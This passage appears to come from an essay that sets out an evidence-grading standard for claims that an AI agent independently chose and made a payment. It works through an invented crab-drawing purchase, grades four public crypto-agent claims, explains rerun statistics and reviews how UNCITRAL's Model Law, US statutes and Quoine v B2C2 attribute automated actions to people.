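The rerun works like the earlier test of configuration lines, except that the instructions stay unchanged and the investigator blocks real payments. It shows whether the system tends to act that way in that situation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues distinguish whether an agent can succeed at a task from whether it can do so consistently across repeated trials. They also warn that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so one recorded choice may be a fluke.

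If the records are complete, a claim about a single payment doesn't need reruns, because the log shows what happened. Reruns are needed to support a claim about the agent's habits, such as that it "likes to support artists".

### Grades of evidence and the wording they permit

| Grade | Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone asserts that the agent did it | "The operator says the agent made the payment" |
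| 1 | The operator gives a detailed account that stays consistent; statements against the operator's interest count for more | "By the operator's consistent account, the agent chose the payment" |
| 2 | Outside traces fit the claim, and somebody has tested them against human explanations | "The traces fit an automated payment and make [a named alternative] unlikely" |
| 3 | An independent party has inspected complete records | "Records inspected by [name] show that the system chose and carried out the payment" |
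| 4 | Cryptographic proofs tie the outputs to a declared configuration, with no outputs missing | "The system chose and carried out the payment" |

A grade rates the evidence, not the agent's autonomy, since complete records can also prove that a person typed every order. Each of the four questions gets its own grade, and the whole claim takes the lowest grade among the questions it depends on. For example, if an operator has perfect proof of what the model wrote but only asserts that nobody reran it, the claim that the system chose the payment gets grade 0.

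Grade 2 requires the investigator to list the ways a person could have produced the same traces, such as a scheduled script or a batch of payments typed in advance, and to explain which of them the traces make unlikely. Without this analysis, even a list of blockchain transfers that looks automatic provides no evidence beyond the operator's word about who decided on them.

At grade 3, the inspector must be free to choose which records to examine and must compare them with sources the operator can't edit, such as the model company's bill. An inspector who sees only a folder the operator prepared is relying on the operator's own description of events, which is grade 1 evidence.

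Grade 4 requires a configuration that people can read. Allen and colleagues divide an automated decision into a person's intent, a program, its input and its output. A proof of correct execution shows that the output came from that program and that input, but not what the person intended. Somebody therefore has to read the configuration to see whether it contains an instruction to make the payment.

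Here, "chose" means that the system's output settled something the instructions had left open. It does not imply understanding or intent, though the word may seem to claim too much about a machine. Reid and colleagues have the same difficulty with "plan", and use it for outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

### Four claims graded

| Claim | What the questions turn up | Grade | Permitted wording |
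|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal made itself a millionaire | Traders gave it the tokens, and Ayrey controlled the wallet | 0 | "Traders sent tokens to a wallet that Ayrey controlled" |
| ai16z's agent made the fund's first trades | The project's own notes put live trading in the future | 0 | "The promoters said an AI managed the fund, but their notes say it was not yet trading" |
| eudaemon_0 decided to write its viral Moltbook post | The account's volume and speed point to a program, but nobody has shown what prompted this post | 2 for publication, 0 for the decision | "A program probably published the post; whether a person asked for it is unknown" |
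| VeriTrade chose to sell ether | Proofs cover the prices and the model's reply, but not the number of runs | 1 at best | "Anthropic's server replied 'sell' to the recorded request; the operator says there were no other runs" |

These grades apply to the claims as worded in the first column, and the evidence for the opposite claim can be better. For example, the ai16z notes went against the project's interest when it published them, so they are good grade 1 evidence that the agent was not yet trading.

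VeriTrade has by far the best evidence of the four, but nobody can count its runs, so the host could still have run the agent repeatedly and picked the reply it wanted. The claim would reach grade 4 with a run counter that the host can't reset, a fully published prompt, and a wallet key that only the agent's program can use.

### One payment worked through

Suppose the invented agent with 20 USDC in its wallet pays an illustrator 5 USDC for a drawing of a crab in a suit. The operator announces that the agent "decided to support a human artist". An independent auditor gets the complete records and finds the following:

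| Question | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person specify it? | Only in general terms | The instructions say to make the account funny and allow up to 10 USDC a day for pictures. They name no artist, drawing or price. The log shows that a timer started the run, and the last human message came three days earlier. |
| Did a person select or approve it? | No | The log and the model company's bill both list 11 calls that morning. The hosting company has no record of a restart. The wallet needs no approval below 10 USDC. |
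| Did the system execute it with credentials it could use alone? | Yes | The signing service received the request from the agent's server two seconds after the model produced a tool call with the same amount and address. The operator had a copy of the access code, but had last logged in to that server on Friday. |
| Does the system choose it again? | Usually | In 20 reruns, the agent bought the same drawing 14 times, bought from another illustrator three times and bought nothing three times. |

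The auditor also shows the instructions and that morning's inputs to five people, who all say the instructions required no particular payment. All four answers are based on records the auditor inspected and compared with other companies' records, so the claim reaches grade 3. The permitted wording is "Records inspected by the auditor show that the system chose this drawing and carried out the payment, within a budget and for a purpose that its operator had set."

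The operator's announcement went further than that. In the log, the model's stated reason for buying the drawing is that followers would find it funny, with no mention of supporting artists. The operator also couldn't claim that the agent had spent its own earnings, because the operator had put the 20 USDC into the wallet.

If the operator had deleted the logs and left little more than the blockchain entry, the strongest permitted wording would be "the operator says", even though the payment would be the same.

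### What 14 reruns out of 20 prove

Fourteen out of 20 is 70%, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 46% to 88%. The count also depends on what qualifies as the same action. If buying any picture qualifies, the result is 17 out of 20, or 85%, with an interval from about 62% to 97%. The auditor should settle this definition before the first run so that whoever reports the result can't pick the more convenient figure.

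The reruns show that the system normally makes this payment in that situation without anyone pushing it to. They also limit how much hidden selection could have contributed. At a purchase rate of 70%, an operator who secretly reran the agent until it bought this drawing would have needed only 1.4 runs on average (1/0.7). At 5%, the average would be 20, and the auditor would have good reason to search harder for missing runs.

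The reruns don't prove that nobody intervened on the Monday, because the operator could have ordered a payment that the agent would probably have made anyway. Ruling that out requires the logs. The six reruns with a different outcome don't show that the original choice wasn't the system's, since a person might also choose differently on another day. If the log of the original run is genuine, the system chose this drawing that morning.

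An auditor needs the agent's instructions to interpret how often it makes a payment across repeated runs. If the instructions leave the payment open, a high rate shows a stable preference. But an agent told to "buy the crab drawing" should buy it in 20 runs out of 20, and that rate shows only that it follows instructions.

The reruns also don't explain why the agent prefers the crab drawing. Suppose the drawing was at the top of the web page the agent read. The auditor could shuffle the items on the page and run the agent 20 more times. If it still buys the crab drawing about 14 times, the order has little effect. If it mostly buys whatever is at the top, the purchase was still the system's choice, but it isn't evidence of the agent's taste.

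Several practical details can spoil the test:

- Some settings make a model always pick its likeliest next word. Twenty reruns are then near copies of one another and provide little more information than one.
- The company that serves the model may have updated or withdrawn it since the payment.
- An operator who does the reruns can run several batches of 20 and publish the best one, so the auditor should run them or see every batch.

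### Who acted, according to the law

The four questions are about which parts of a payment the system caused and which parts a person caused. Legal liability, meaning who must keep a promise or pay for harm, is a separate matter. By default, the law attributes an automated action to a person, even if the system made every choice.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting sets out this principle in detail. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 as a template for national laws and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to perform it. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this.

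The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". Its drafters left the word "decision" out of one article to avoid implying that a system has a will of its own. Attribution in this legal sense means linking an output to a person "to the exclusion of the system itself", so an output can never be attributed to the system.

To find that person, the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. The operator of the picture-buying agent deployed it, set its budget and got the drawing, so in law the operator bought it. The auditor's finding that the system chose the drawing is also true. According to the guide, attribution is usually a first step towards deciding liability but doesn't settle it.

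An optional article protects users from some unexpected actions by their agents. Suppose the agent had offered the illustrator 500 USDC for the 5 USDC drawing. The illustrator could not hold the operator to that offer if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the illustrator knew, or should have known, that the operator didn't expect it.

The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and it covers only contracts, so it would not directly apply to a case about an insulting post. Legislation takes time, and the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes a joint project with UNCITRAL to write clauses that businesses can put in their own contracts in the meantime.

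American law has had a similar starting point since 1999, when the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model for state laws. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide, every state except New York has adopted it. The act's official comments call an "electronic agent" a tool of the person who uses it, and make that person generally responsible for the results. The term covers any program that acts without a person's review, even a fixed script, so a court's use of it doesn't indicate whether the program involves AI. The drafters foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition accordingly.

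Maine's law, *Automated transaction*, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The federal statute, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, protects contracts formed by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The software company TinyFish points out that the statute never explains what makes an action attributable.

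*Quoine v B2C2* shows how a court treated programs that traded unsupervised. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had reversed trades between B2C2's program and other traders, and argued that those traders had acted by mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that the programs had formed contracts, although neither side knew beforehand that the trades would happen or on what terms. To judge whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the court examined what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades occurred. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the majority found he lacked the required knowledge. Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

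The court limited this reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The picture-buying agent isn't deterministic, since it bought the drawing in only 14 of 20 identical situations. It is much harder to infer what a programmer had in mind from a payment when nobody wrote a rule that leads to that payment. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to assess the state of mind of a system's user, but left the matter to judges.

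### Objections to the standard

The standard allows instructions and approvals as long as people mention them, as they would for a clerk: "She found the supplier, and her manager signed off." Investigators already ask similar questions about people. When a bank discovers an unauthorised trade, they ask who ordered it, who approved it and whose login made it. Critics could still object that few human employees would pass, since a clerk follows instructions, needs approval for large payments, uses the company's bank login and can't be rerun. Of these, only the rerun is an unusual demand, and it is reasonable because investigators can copy an agent's saved state.

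The objection is stronger for everyday speech. People don't need an audit to say that a colleague chose the restaurant or that an agent picked the apples in their grocery order. The higher grades are for claims that others rely on when they buy a token, cite a study or assign blame. The clerk can also testify under oath and be punished for lying. An agent's explanation of its own action is just more output from the model, so investigators need records where they might accept a person's testimony.

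Another criticism is that every action has too many causes to be attributed to anyone. The crab payment depended on the company that trained the model, the operator who filled the wallet, the illustrator who advertised the drawing and the programmers who wrote the payment software. The standard is applied to particular decisions within the payment, and it is often clear who made them. The operator set the budget, for example, and the system picked the drawing. The standard doesn't assign each party a percentage of the payment, and no such division would be sound, because the payment would not have happened if any one of them had been missing.

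Some points should be attributed to both the operator and the AI system. If the operator had added "crabs are funny" to the instructions, and reruns showed that this line raised the chance of the purchase from 10% to 70%, the finding for the choice should be "both". Shared causes also arise in law. The test in UNCITRAL's guide is which person has "the strongest link" to an action, even where several people had some control or benefit.

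A more practical worry is that operators will try to escape blame for a harmful payment by citing a finding that "the system chose and carried out" the payment. That finding would help them little in court. Under article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system isn't by itself an excuse for breaking a legal rule. The lawyers Klungness and Rosenthal, in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, write that the Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly warned companies that using AI doesn't change how consumer-protection rules apply. They add that people harmed by an agent could sue the company for negligence in deploying or managing it. Proof that the agent acted alone might even support such a claim, if a careful company would have had someone supervise it.

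To reach grade 3, the operator must also hand over complete records, including the instructions, any earlier warnings and the times when someone read the logs and did nothing. These records could matter a great deal in court. In *Quoine*, the judges were willing to consider what a person learned after writing the program if that person then kept it running to exploit a mistake. An operator who refuses to open the records can reach grade 2 at most, and only if outside traces make the human explanations unlikely. Without such traces, the only support for the claim is the operator's own denial, which deserves little weight.

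The law is much less useful against an operator nobody can identify. A headline such as "AI empties customer's wallet" can also protect a known operator's reputation, whatever a court later decides. Anyone who uses the strongest wording should therefore state the operator's part in the same sentence, as in "The system chose and carried out the payment, one day after its operator removed the spending limit."
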